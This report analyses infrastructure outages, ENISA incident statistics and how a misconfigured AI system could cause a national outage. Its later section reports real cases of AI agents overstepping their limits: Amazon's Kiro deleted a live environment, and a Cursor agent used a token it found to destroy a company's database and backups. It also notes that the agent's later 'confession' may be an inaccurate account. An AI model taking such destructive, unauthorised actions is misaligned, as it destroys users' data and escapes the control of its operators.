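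The events also differ in the warning that preceded them, which was clearest for Storm Éowyn. According to the Met Office's *A look back on Storm Éowyn*, British forecasters issued an amber warning for Northern Ireland on 22 January and a red one on 23 January, the day before the storm, when the government also sent emergency alerts to people in the red areas. Ireland's forecasters put the whole country under a red warning. Utilities can use a day's notice to call in crews, but they cannot shelter thousands of kilometres of line from the wind.

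In Spain, the voltage had been fluctuating more than usual since about 9:00, and power had oscillated across the grid twice in the half hour before the collapse. Operators noticed and suppressed the oscillations, but they had no comparable warning of the cascade that followed.

At the large Polish heat plant, suspicious activity began between March and May 2025, and security software detected a probable attempt to steal passwords. This could have given a much longer warning than the storm did, but only to someone who recognised it. The intruder worked mostly in business hours and used the same remote-access tools as the staff. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people carried out the spring break-in and the December attack.

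The Polish attacks exploited default passwords that many farms shared, and the Iberian accident exposed a rule that many Spanish plants shared. Some operator workstations at the Polish farms had a different administrator password, which the intruders tried and failed to break, and those machines were left undamaged. This is an example of the beta-factor model, since a small difference between two copies saved one of them. Éowyn spread differently, causing thousands of separate breaks across the area where the wind was strong.

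Recovery times depended more on physical damage than on intent. In Spain and Portugal, operators had to restart a grid rather than rebuild it, but attempts to restart several regions from their own power plants failed, and telephone systems broke down at distribution companies and generators. In Ireland, crews had thousands of faults to repair. ESB Networks' *Power restored to 729,000 customers impacted by Storm Éowyn* (2025) reported that about 39,000 customers were still without electricity nine days after the storm. Ukraine's outage lasted six hours, the shortest of the three.

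Unlike storms, attackers can deliberately make repairs harder. In Poland, they changed passwords and gave devices unreachable network addresses so engineers could not easily reconfigure them. Staff at the smaller heat plant began restoring equipment at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruders remained in the network until after 10:00. If they had wanted to, the intruders might have undone the repairs as fast as staff made them.

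### Whether intent matters in a fragile system

Some safety researchers would say that this comparison puts too much weight on the cause. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems are bound to have accidents because of their design. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in unforeseen ways, and tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Small failures that would be harmless separately then combine into a disaster. Safety devices can increase the risk by adding more parts and interactions. If Perrow is right, it matters little whether the first small failure comes from a technician's mistake or a deliberate attack.

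The Iberian blackout fits much of this description. Operators suppressed the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting power lines, but this raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped at times during the oscillations. When the voltage began to climb a few minutes later, they needed those reactors back but had to reconnect them by hand and did not have enough time.

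This accident fits Perrow's claim of inevitability less well, because people could have prevented it with equipment and knowledge they already had. UKERC says the conditions that day were challenging but "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". Spain's grid operator had already identified the weakness in the rules for renewable plants and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. ENTSO-E's panel considers the remedies technically feasible today.

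Nancy Leveson reaches a similar conclusion about intent but does not treat accidents as inevitable. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she describes safety as a problem of control. A system has to stay within certain limits, such as a maximum voltage, and an accident happens when the people and machines responsible do not keep it there. This can happen even when every component works correctly. She and William Young applied this approach to security in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014). They recommend that engineers start by identifying the states a system must never enter, rather than by listing possible attackers, and then block those states whatever might cause them.

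The smaller Polish heat plant shows why this is attractive. Contractors were doing maintenance there when the turbine stopped, and the company at first assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake. A mistake could have put the plant in the same undesirable state. CERT Polska's main advice is to stop devices on private mobile networks from communicating freely with one another. This would have blocked the intruders' route, and would also keep a badly configured device at one site from interfering with equipment at another.

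Attackers deliberately look for a system's dangerous states, while accidents and storms lead to them unintentionally. Suppose a control system has a million possible combinations of settings and conditions, and only one causes a blackout. If one combination occurs at random each day, the dangerous one will occur about once every 2,700 years. An attacker who identifies it can produce it as soon as she has access. Real conditions are not random, as the sunny day in Spain showed, but the difference is still large. In Poland, the intruders explored the smaller plant's network from 18 to 25 December before they touched the turbine on the 29th.

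An attacker can also come back after a repair. If a system has ten dangerous states that are equally likely to arise by accident, and engineers eliminate one, they can expect a tenth fewer accidents. But an attacker who relied on that state will look for one of the other nine. When a crew replaces a fallen power line with a stronger one, the repair doesn't affect where the next storm strikes. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* notes that attackers caused another power cut in Ukraine in 2016, a year after the first.

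Leveson's method is still useful despite this reply, since every dangerous state that engineers eliminate is one fewer for an attacker to find. The reply is a stronger objection to leaving a dangerous state in place on the grounds that it seems improbable. A one-in-a-million chance that three controllers will fail together is reassuring if the threat is worn-out parts, but not if someone can switch off all three.

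## What outage records show about frequency and harm

An attacker who can choose the worst moment ought to do more harm than a technician who makes a mistake at an arbitrary time. Outage records allow a rough test of this because they count how often each cause led to a failure and how many people lost service. The most useful European record is ENISA's annual summary of major telecoms incidents, which goes back to 2012. According to mobilenet.cz's *Výpadků sítí v Evropě přibývá. Proč operátoři při krizi raději vypínají 5G?* (2026), a Czech article, complete figures for 2025 were due in July 2026. No 2025 edition appears to be public yet, so the latest figures are for 2024.

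### Telecoms outages in 2024

National authorities reported 188 major incidents to ENISA for 2024, of which 178 were service outages. Naydenov and colleagues put the total loss at 1,743 million user hours. The table breaks down the incidents and losses by root cause. It also shows the average user hours lost per incident, with the 2023 average in the last column.

| Root cause | Incidents, 2024 | User hours lost, 2024 | Average per incident, 2024 | Average per incident, 2023 |
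|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 (60%) | 548 million (31%) | 4.8 million | 35.8 million |
| Human errors | 35 (19%) | 402 million (23%) | 11.5 million | 5.7 million |
| Natural phenomena | 25 (13%) | 605 million (35%) | 24.2 million | 6.0 million |
| Malicious actions | 15 (8%) | 184 million (11%) | 12.3 million | 13.4 million |

The ranking of the causes depends on the measure. System failures were by far the most common cause, but natural phenomena led to the most lost user hours. Malicious actions rank last on both measures but second by average loss per incident, where system failures rank last. The 8% figure can be cited as evidence that attacks are a minor problem, but the average malicious incident led to two and a half times as many lost user hours as the average system failure.

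For an operator estimating expected loss per year, total harm is the better guide because it combines frequency and severity. Malicious actions caused about a tenth of total harm in 2024, and human errors and system failures together caused more than half.

The averages are also unstable. Without three arson attacks that accounted for 93 million lost user hours, the average for malicious actions would drop to 7.6 million, well below the average for human errors. The 2023 column is stronger evidence of this instability, since system failures had the highest average that year and the lowest a year later. The average for malicious actions hardly changed, but with only 15 or 16 incidents a year, that could easily be chance.

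Arson, cable cuts (61 million user hours) and cable theft (30 million) account for all 184 million user hours lost to malicious actions. On these figures, cyberattacks caused almost no loss of service for European telecoms users in 2024. From 2012 to 2024, however, denial-of-service attacks made up nearly half of malicious incidents, while attackers exploited a software vulnerability in only 2%.

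Of the recorded failures, faulty software changes and updates most resemble a misconfigured AI system. In 2024, 29 such incidents caused 524 million lost user hours, or about 18 million each. Authorities classified 13 of them as human errors, and those 13 averaged 26 million, slightly more than the average natural disaster. The other 22 human errors, many of them cut cables, averaged less than 3 million. This difference is what we would expect from the beta-factor model, since a faulty update, unlike most cut cables, is a shared cause of failure.

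### Thirteen years of figures

Between 2012 and 2024, authorities reported 1,930 telecoms incidents. System failures caused 65% of them, human errors 20%, natural phenomena 10% and malicious actions 6%. System failures were the most common cause every year.

The cause of the greatest harm varies much more from year to year. It was natural phenomena in 2024 and system failures in 2023, when they accounted for 3,439 million of 3,906 million user hours. Simoco's *An insight from the ENISA Telecom Security Incident report* (2024), a vendor's summary of an earlier ENISA report, attributes most of that report's 5,106 million user hours to human errors. The leading cause differs in each of these three annual reports, so a single year is not a sound basis for a ranking.

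User hours lost fell by more than half from 2023 to 2024, even though the number of incidents rose. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that networks may be becoming more resilient, but in their breakdown the whole decline comes from faulty software changes. These accounted for 2,731 million lost user hours in 2023 and 524 million in 2024. That fall of about 2,200 million is slightly larger than the total decline, so losses from all other causes rose a little. Faulty changes made up about 15% of incidents in both years, so their losses fell because each one did less damage on average, not because there were fewer of them. Operators may have become better at limiting the damage from a bad update, or they may just have avoided a very large one in 2024.

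Changes in reporting also affect the trend. European telecoms law now covers online services such as WhatsApp and Skype as well as traditional operators. These services accounted for 4% of reported incidents in 2021 and 26% in 2022, and Naydenov and his co-authors think they may explain a peak in incidents in those two years. *ENISA provides data related to major telecom security incidents in 2021* (Paganini, 2022) puts the 2021 total at 168. Online services can also add greatly to user hours. A six-hour failure of a messaging service with 100 million European users would add 600 million, about as many as all the natural phenomena of 2024. Most countries have also lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years, so some of the growth in recorded incidents comes from increased reporting.

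A bigger change came in October 2024, when a new EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2, replaced the telecoms rules and brought many sectors under one reporting system. In *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, the Austrian computer emergency response team, notes that malicious actions suddenly overtook system failures in ENISA's combined statistics for 2025. ENISA's charts include no explanation. Lendl compares this to hospital statistics in which accidents caused most emergencies every year until violence suddenly caused half of them. He would want to know whether violence had really increased or the hospitals had changed their forms.

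Lendl suspects that NIS2 partly explains the rise in the malicious share of reported incidents. In Austria's data, organisations that report voluntarily describe malicious activity much more often than those that have to report, so a rise in voluntary reports could increase that share by itself. ENISA's *Incident Reporting with CIRAS v2 Manual* shows that the new form accepts both voluntary and mandatory reports and lets an authority select several root causes for one incident. Lendl doubts that the numbers are fit for decision-making. Attacks may really have increased, but the published charts are not enough to determine whether they did.

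The shares also depend on which sectors are counted. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025), summarising a report on incidents in Europe, attributes 51% to system failures and 37% to malicious actions. The malicious share is far above the 8% for telecoms, which suggests that one sector's figures are a poor guide to another's.

### A sector where attacks do most of the harm

Companies that provide electronic signatures, timestamps and website certificates are known in EU law as trust service providers. Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2024*, sort their incidents by the same root causes, with a very different result:

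| Root cause | Incidents, 2024 | User hours lost | Average per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 28 | 42 million | 1.5 million |
| Human errors | 10 | 4 million | 0.4 million |
| Malicious actions | 6 | 571 million | 95 million |
| Natural phenomena | 0 | 0 | – |

In 2024, six malicious incidents caused more than 92% of the loss. The share was similar in 2023, when nine malicious incidents caused 98% of a much larger total. However, system failures caused the most incidents in the sector, followed by human errors, much as in telecoms.

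The difference makes sense, because a mobile network has thousands of masts and cables exposed to the weather, while a signature provider mainly has servers. Criminals also have more to gain from attacking a signature provider, since someone who controls another person's electronic signature can sign contracts in that person's name.

The two sets of user hours may not measure the same harm. Half of the malicious incidents involved tampering with personal data, and one of the anonymised examples is a leak of customers' signing credentials, after which the provider cancelled the affected certificates and informed the users. For those customers, the main harm may have been the risk of fraud rather than a loss of service. The 92% figure is therefore good evidence that attacks can cause most of the harm in a sector, but weaker evidence about outages.

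### Electricity and the effect of one bad day

The Czech energy regulator measures interruptions by the electricity that customers did not receive. mobilenet.cz reports that the figure for the transmission grid rose from 58 megawatt hours in 2024 to 2,349 in 2025. A single blackout on 4 July caused 2,277 megawatt hours, or 97%, of the 2025 total. The other six interruptions that year averaged 12 megawatt hours each. An analyst with only the 2024 data would have had no reason to expect a fortyfold increase.

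The European blackouts compared earlier show the same problem. The 2015 attack in Ukraine caused a loss of roughly 1.4 million user hours of electricity. If the average person affected by the Iberian accident was without electricity for eight hours, that accident caused a loss of about 400 million user hours, nearly 300 times as many. This ratio compares only one accident with one attack, so it does not show how harmful accidents generally are relative to attacks. A second successful attack, on a larger grid, could change the ratio completely.

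### What the counts leave out

Records of attacks give a very different impression from records of outages. ENISA analysed 8,257 incidents in the EU in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026). Just over half were denial-of-service attacks, many of them on government websites, and another 39.5% involved unauthorised access. ENISA collected most of the incidents from open sources, so attacks that somebody announced or a journalist noticed are overrepresented.

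*2024 Telecommunications Cyber Threat Overview* (Boutemeur, 2025) reports 30 cybersecurity incidents in the telecoms sector in 2024 and names espionage groups such as Salt Typhoon among the threats. Yet hackers caused almost none of the user hours lost to outages that year. These findings are compatible because spies who want to read messages need the network to keep working.

Besides spying, some intruders may be prepositioning, which means gaining access to a system now in order to use it later. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, found that espionage and prepositioning together made up 38% of the malicious activity it recorded in 2025. EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* describes Chinese-linked groups as preferring stealth and espionage, and says a link to prepositioning is possible. An intruder can wait inside a power company for five years without adding to its outage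 statistics. If he has access to twenty companies, he may then disrupt all of them on the same day, a possibility that averages of past outages don't reflect.

Defences also distort the figures. The attack on Polish energy plants in December 2025 cut off nobody's electricity, so it adds nothing to a total of user hours lost. Suppose a country's operators face 100 serious attacks a year and stop 95, leaving five outages in their records. If they cut their security budgets and stop only 80, the records will contain 20 outages, even though the attacks are the same. A low share of malicious outages is therefore poor evidence that security spending is unnecessary.

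This argument also holds for accidents and natural hazards, though people tend to apply it only to attacks. Engineers catch bad updates in testing, replace worn insulation and build substations above the flood line. For every cause, the records show the failures that got past existing precautions, and the number they prevented is unknown.

The number of incidents in outage records depends on the reporting threshold. ANCOM, the Romanian telecoms regulator, recorded more than 900 incidents affecting mobile services in 2025, several times the 188 that ENISA received from all of Europe for 2024. In the United States, the industry group USTelecom counted more than 18,000 criminal attacks on communications networks in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Over 18,000 attacks reported on US telecoms networks in 2025*. The attacks disrupted service for 11.8 million customers, or about 650 per attack.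 USTelecom has an interest in drawing attention to these crimes, but even if its count is accurate, most of the attacks were probably too small to reach a European summary of major incidents. A threshold that removes thousands of small attacks and keeps a few large floods will make natural hazards appear to cause a larger share of incidents than they do.

The number of attacks, and whether it is rising or falling, also depends on what is counted as one attack. Help Net Security describes a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, on a Swedish IT supplier. It affected around 200 municipalities and regional authorities, so an analyst could record one incident or 200. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, by Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, reports that the number of operations fell from 211 in 2024 to 179 in 2025, while the number of EU targets they affected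 rose from 357 to 388.

Governments also fail to report incidents they know about. In September 2025, a ransomware attack on an aviation technology provider disrupted airports in London, Brussels, Berlin and Dublin. CNA's *Poor data sharing undermining EU cyber defences, auditors say* reports the European Court of Auditors' finding that none of the affected states notified ENISA. No EU state has reported a "large-scale" cybersecurity incident since 2016, although the term officially covers any attack affecting at least two members. The telecoms figures for 2024 also include no cross-border incidents, and 12 of the 24 bodies that supervise trust services reported no incidents at all. Some of these zeros may be accurate, but the auditors' findings make it unwise to assume that they are.

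Even when an incident is reported, the recorded cause may be wrong. If the smaller Polish heat plant had kept to its first explanation for the stopped turbine, a statistician would have counted an attack as a human error. Errors in the other direction are possible too. In one of the trust services examples, a provider hit by ransomware disconnected all its systems as a precaution, although the attack had not reached the systems behind its signatures. The authority recorded a malicious action. That is reasonable, since the provider would not have disconnected anything otherwise, but the provider's own decision stopped the service.

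The last gap is the hardest to close, because it concerns disasters that haven't happened yet. Suppose a certain kind of national failure has a 1-in-50 chance of happening each year. The probability that a 13-year record contains no example of it is:

0.98¹³ ≈ 0.77

A 13-year outage record would probably miss a rare disaster. Even a failure with a 1-in-5 chance of happening each year would be absent from about one in 18 such records. Thirteen years without a disaster is good evidence that disasters don't happen every other year, but it can't rule out rarer ones.

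### Whether the records can give a base rate for AI accidents

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in the past. To calculate one for AI accidents in infrastructure, an analyst would need to know how many outages AI systems have caused, how many such systems have been running, and for how long.

ENISA's reports don't show how often AI failures cause outages or how much harm they do. The causes they describe include software bugs, hardware failures, faulty updates and procedural flaws, but not AI. The Czech electricity figures measure lost energy, so they wouldn't reveal an AI failure either. AI may still have caused outages that were recorded under other causes. In one of the trust services examples, a configuration problem in a supporting system stopped customers from signing and timestamping documents. The authority recorded a system failure,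 with "software bug" and "configuration issue" as the technical causes. If the misconfigured system had been an AI model, the entry could have been the same. ENISA's new form has a free-text field where an authority could mention AI, but free-text answers are hard to count.

The number of AI systems in use is also missing, and it matters just as much. If an investigator found that AI systems were responsible for ten of the 29 faulty software changes of 2024, the outage rate would still depend on how many such systems European operators were running. With 1,000 systems, there would be one major outage per 100 systems per year, which is alarming. With 100,000, there would be one per 10,000. The rate would also go out of date quickly if operators were giving AI more control each year.

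The record for faulty software changes is the best available substitute for data on accidental AI failures. In telecoms, these changes caused about 15% of major incidents in both 2023 and 2024, and accounted for 70% of lost user hours in 2023 and 30% in 2024. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a bad change to an AI system could also cause a large outage without any attacker. The record also gives a rough idea of the size of such an outage, at least in telecoms, where the average faulty change caused the loss of over 100 million user hours in 2023 and 18 million in 2024.

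These figures do not transfer well to power grids. A telecoms company that installs a bad update can often restore service by going back to the old version. A grid company that has disconnected a region by mistake also has to restart the grid, which can take much longer. The figures also describe mostly non-AI software, so they can't show whether AI makes faulty changes more frequent, or harder to notice and reverse.

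## How a misconfigured AI system could cause an outage, and what has happened so far

A wrong setting in an AI system can cut off customers only if the system's output reaches a switch, a valve or a program that controls one. So the damage depends first on how much authority the operator has given the AI.

### Three levels of AI control

Advisory AI gives a person information or a recommendation, and the person decides what to do. It might forecast tomorrow's demand or suggest which power line to take out of service. Bounded AI acts by itself, but within limits that another device enforces. It might charge and discharge a group of batteries while a separate controller keeps their power below 20 megawatts. AI with direct control operates equipment without a person's approval or a separately enforced limit, so neither would stop it from opening forty circuit breakers.

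A model can move between these levels without any change to its code. If an operator has accepted the last 500 recommendations and has ten seconds to judge the next one, her approval may be a formality. Bounded AI becomes AI with direct control if an engineer lets it edit the file that sets its limits.

Grid operators have published mostly about advisory AI. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes tools that give control-room staff real-time insights and recommendations so they can decide faster. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, studied AI in grid operation from 2022 to 2024, with an interest in helping operators who have too much data to follow. The small models on local controllers that CISA describes are closer to bounded AI if something else enforces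 their limits. PNNL, a US national laboratory, lists a project on real-time emergency control by deep reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error. The listing shows research interest in direct control, but not that any grid uses it.

Regulators are only beginning to find out what AI utilities have installed. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year. The first reports were due in mid-November. The article mentions AI used for inspections, outage modelling and customer service, none of which requires AI to operate a breaker. An official nevertheless called the possible failure or misconfiguration of AI a "new risk category", and *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026)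 reports that regulators see new risks in the growing use of AI to manage utilities.

Connecticut's attorney general said in October 2026 that utilities were certainly using AI, but that the extent of their use was not public. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that he has asked for details of each system, including the level of human oversight, which is needed to tell whether the AI advises operators or controls equipment directly. In Europe, Curro, Andreadou and colleagues (2025) collected data from electricity distribution companies on how they are implementing the EU's AI Act, and describe the result as a first overview. ENTSO-E (2025) lists the safe deployment of AI tools among the things Europe's electricity system still needs.

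Gartner does not name any network where AI can disconnect customers without approval. The public evidence doesn't rule one out, but the following example is hypothetical.

### A misplaced decimal in a load-shedding scheme

Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz. The frequency falls when customers use more electricity than power stations generate, and if it falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage and the whole grid can collapse. To prevent a collapse, grid companies deliberately disconnect some customers, which is called load shedding.

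The EU's 2017 electricity emergency and restoration code sets the first compulsory stage of demand disconnection for continental Europe at 49.0 hertz, 1.0 hertz below normal. At that point each country disconnects 5% of its demand. More stages follow, and by 48.0 hertz about 45% of demand is off.

Reserves handle smaller deviations. Under a companion EU guideline, also from 2017, continental Europe keeps 3,000 megawatts ready to respond automatically. The response is proportional to the deviation, and the whole reserve is in use at 0.2 hertz. At 0.1 hertz, half the reserve is still unused and nobody should lose electricity.

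Suppose a grid company in a country with 50,000 megawatts of demand gives an AI system direct control of load shedding. The system chooses which districts to disconnect once the frequency deviation passes a threshold. An engineer means to set the threshold to 1.0 hertz but enters 0.1.

1. The company copies the setting to all its substations. For two days nothing happens, because the frequency stays close to 50 hertz.
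2. Power stations producing 1,800 megawatts fail in a neighbouring country. The reserves supply 1,500 megawatts for every 0.1 hertz, so the deviation is 1,800 ÷ 15,000 = 0.12 hertz, and the frequency settles at 49.88. This is an ordinary disturbance.
3. The controller treats it as an emergency and disconnects 5% of the country's demand, or 2,500 megawatts. About one customer in twenty loses power.
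4. The grid now has 700 megawatts too much, and the frequency settles at about 50.05 hertz. The deviation is back under 0.1, so the controller stops.

The outage is large and pointless, but it isn't national. Disconnecting customers raises the frequency, which removes the condition that triggered the disconnection. (The calculation ignores everything except the reserves, but a fuller one would give the same result.)

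The fault would become national only if the controller had a second defect. Suppose it measures the size of the frequency deviation but not its direction, and disconnects 10% of demand at a time. It then removes 5,000 megawatts, which leaves a surplus of 3,200, more than the reserves can absorb. The frequency climbs past 50.2 hertz. The controller registers another emergency and disconnects another 10%, which increases the surplus. Eventually generators disconnect because the frequency is too high, and the lightly loaded lines may push up the voltage, as they did in Spain. A conventional low-frequency relay could not cause this, since it responds only when the frequency is low.

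Several barriers could stop the fault before then:

| Barrier | What it would do | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | Reject any threshold below, say, 0.8 hertz | Nobody defined a range, or the engineer can override it |
| Trial run | Replay last month's frequency data and reveal needless disconnections | The company tests only emergencies, or skips the test |
| Operator approval | Let staff see that 49.88 hertz is not an emergency | The company left approval out because load shedding has to be fast |
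| Independent relay | Block the breakers unless its own reading is below 49.0 hertz | Its wiring lets it open breakers but not block them |
| Rate limit | Stop after 5% of demand until a person allows more | The limit is too high, or the controller can change it |

The spiral would begin only if all five failed or were missing. The failures may share a cause, which would make this more likely than it sounds. If one hurried engineer writes the setting, the permitted range and the test, and believes that 0.1 is correct, then 0.1 will pass both the range check and the trial run.

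Operator approval is the safeguard people most often propose for AI, but it is the hardest to use here because a person who has to approve every disconnection may do so too late. The *CMEP May 2026 Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in part of the United States, relays an alert from NERC, the North American reliability regulator. The alert concerns computing facilities whose electricity consumption drops or oscillates within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses".

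An independent relay is fast enough, but only if engineers connect it in the right way. Protective devices often work in parallel, so that any one of them can open the breaker. A healthy relay then does nothing to stop a faulty controller. Suppose each device misjudges 1 disturbance in 100, either by disconnecting customers needlessly or by missing a real emergency, and that the devices fail independently:

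| Arrangement | Needless disconnection | Missed emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two devices can disconnect | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Both of two devices must agree | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Any two of three must agree | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The misplaced decimal makes the controller misjudge every disturbance between 0.1 and 1.0 hertz. If either device can disconnect customers on its own, every such disturbance causes a needless outage. If both must agree, the probability falls to 1 in 100. But requiring agreement makes a missed emergency 200 times as likely, and a missed emergency can bring down the whole grid. The rate limit involves a similar trade-off, because a cap of 5% would be disastrous if the grid really had to shed 45%.

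### Outages in which an AI system took the action

The best-known real case happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's own AI coding agent, change a live system. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks itself, for instance by running commands.) The Financial Times reported the case in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to their account, relayed in Landymore's *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the disruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as a human operator and required no second approval.

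Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. PC Gamer's *'The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention'* quotes a further statement placing the event in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. Amazon said Kiro normally asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

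Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved but called their involvement a "coincidence". The two accounts differ over which link in the chain of events to call the cause. In engineers' terms, the excessive permission was a fault, and it did no harm until something used it to delete a working system. Amazon is right that a person with the same permission could have done this by hand, but that doesn't show that a person would have. Settling this would require knowing how often engineers and AI tools with equal permissions make destructive changes. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its published reply gives no figures.

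There are also reasons for caution about both accounts, since the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro. Quinn's (2026) critical commentary, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes the tone of Amazon's response as closer to "coping" than informing. Amazon's statements also seem to conflict on whether there was a second outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says that another incident involved a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. In its published reply, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but Landymore quotes the company as saying that the error was the user's "in both instances". Both statements could be true if the other incident did not affect AWS customers.

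Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Peer review serves the same purpose as operator approval in the load-shedding example, but it works better for cloud systems because an engineer can usually wait ten minutes for a colleague.

The outage was small by AWS's standards. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* contrasts it with the much larger one of October 2025, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software. Amazon had a serious failure of conventional automation and a minor one involving AI within about two months.

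In March 2026, Amazon responded to another report, about outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of them involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again denied that AI was the cause, and said its systems had let the team's error spread further than it should have. If this account is right, the tool only gave advice. The case still shows that a person between the AI and the equipment does not always stop a bad recommendation.

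In April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a Texas company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It found an access token (a digital key) elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the database and all its backups in nine seconds. No confirmation was required, and there were no restrictions on what the token could do.

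IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. The company restored part of its data from a backup, but gaps remained. Most of this account comes from the founder, Jer Crane, who blamed AI infrastructure in general. Others pointed out that user error could not be ruled out. Crane also published a "written confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible but inaccurate explanation of its behaviour. The missing confirmation step and the unrestricted token are better evidence, because engineers can check them.

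These incidents show that an AI system with direct control can cause an outage nobody wanted, although none of the affected systems was critical infrastructure in the way a power grid or payment network is.

### What AI adds to an ordinary software accident

A misplaced decimal can cause an outage without AI, so if AI makes software accidents worse, it must be for other reasons. Four such reasons come up repeatedly.

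The most discussed problem is opacity, the difficulty of predicting from the settings what a system will do. The AWS case is better evidence of this than a mistyped threshold. Amazon could have read the engineer's permissions beforehand, but could not have predicted from them that Kiro would delete the environment. An agent with such excessive permissions exposes the company to anything the agent might try, whereas a conventional script would have run only the commands its author wrote.

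But engineers can restrict a model without understanding it. A token that could not delete databases would have protected PocketOS from any agent, however unpredictable. Crane made a similar point when he called written instructions to a model "advisory, not enforcing". Opacity is therefore a strong argument against direct control, but a much weaker one against bounded AI.

A second concern is that a model trained on past conditions may respond badly to new ones, and power grids are changing quickly. In July 2026, a power line failed near Washington, and data centres across northern Virginia switched to their own backup supplies. According to *Обвалена лінія електропередач виявила зростаючу проблему центру обробки даних зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account based on American reporting, the regional grid lost about 3.1 gigawatts of demand, or 3% of the total, in about 30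 seconds. Nobody lost power, but lights flickered across the region and the grid took more than ten minutes to settle. A similar event had occurred two years earlier, but the training data of an older model would have included nothing like either event.

Fixed rules also fail in conditions that their designers did not expect, as Spain's automatic load shedding did in April 2025. But an engineer can look up what a fixed rule assumes and check whether that still holds, which is much harder with a learned model. For power grids, though, this concern about learned models is inferred from how they work. The outages described above came from coding tools, and it isn't clear that unfamiliar conditions caused any of them.

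Speed is the least convincing of the four, at least for grids. Relays have opened breakers in a fraction of a second for decades. The Iberian grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and the Virginian data centres disconnected in about 30, without any reported decision by AI. Speed matters more where people used to do the work slowly, as with the company data that was destroyed in nine seconds. An engineer who has to find a token, type a deletion command and read a warning has several chances to change her mind, and an agent removes those pauses unless someone puts them back.

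The last concern is that many companies might use the same model, so that one error affects them all at once. This would be another common-cause failure, like the one in Virginia, where many separate data centres reacted to one disturbance in the same way and together acted like a single very large customer. AI did not cause that reaction, however, and equipment without AI can be just as uniform. European law even requires countries across the continent to begin load shedding at the same frequency, 49.0 hertz, so that they share the burden in an emergency.

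AI models may be less uniform than relays if each company trains its own on local data, or more uniform if most companies buy theirs from a few suppliers. There is little public information on which is happening. Connecticut's attorney general has asked about third-party vendors, and the answers would help show which it is.

### Whether a national outage has happened

By late November 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that a misconfigured AI system had caused an outage on the scale Gartner forecasts.

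The nearest candidate is a series of failures in the United States that month, which affected air traffic, banks, Microsoft's email service and an internal system at the National Security Agency. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said on television that AI was probably responsible. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, presents this as close to an official admission, but the evidence is much weaker than that. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that Mullin was repeating a claim from an unnamed person in the technology industry that AI programs were rewriting and repairing code faster than older systems could cope with. He also called the incidents unrelated, which is hard to reconcile with a single explanation for all of them.

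The aviation failure was national in scale. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, attributes more than 18,000 cancelled flights to one faulty router in Arkansas that disrupted air traffic communications. A G20 country lost an important part of its transport system without an attacker, but the cause was an old piece of network hardware rather than an AI system. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that the problems at the banks and the security agency were linked to badly implemented repairs of flaws that AI had found. This differs from an AI system misoperating equipment.

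None of the year's large power cuts is a confirmed case either. UA.News' *A blackout occurred in Israel due to a short circuit* (2026) reports that a fault at a power station cut electricity to several Israeli cities on 26 November. It also mentions a complete blackout in Cuba in September and simultaneous cuts in four Central Asian countries in August, and it attributes none of these outages to AI. None of these countries belongs to the G20.

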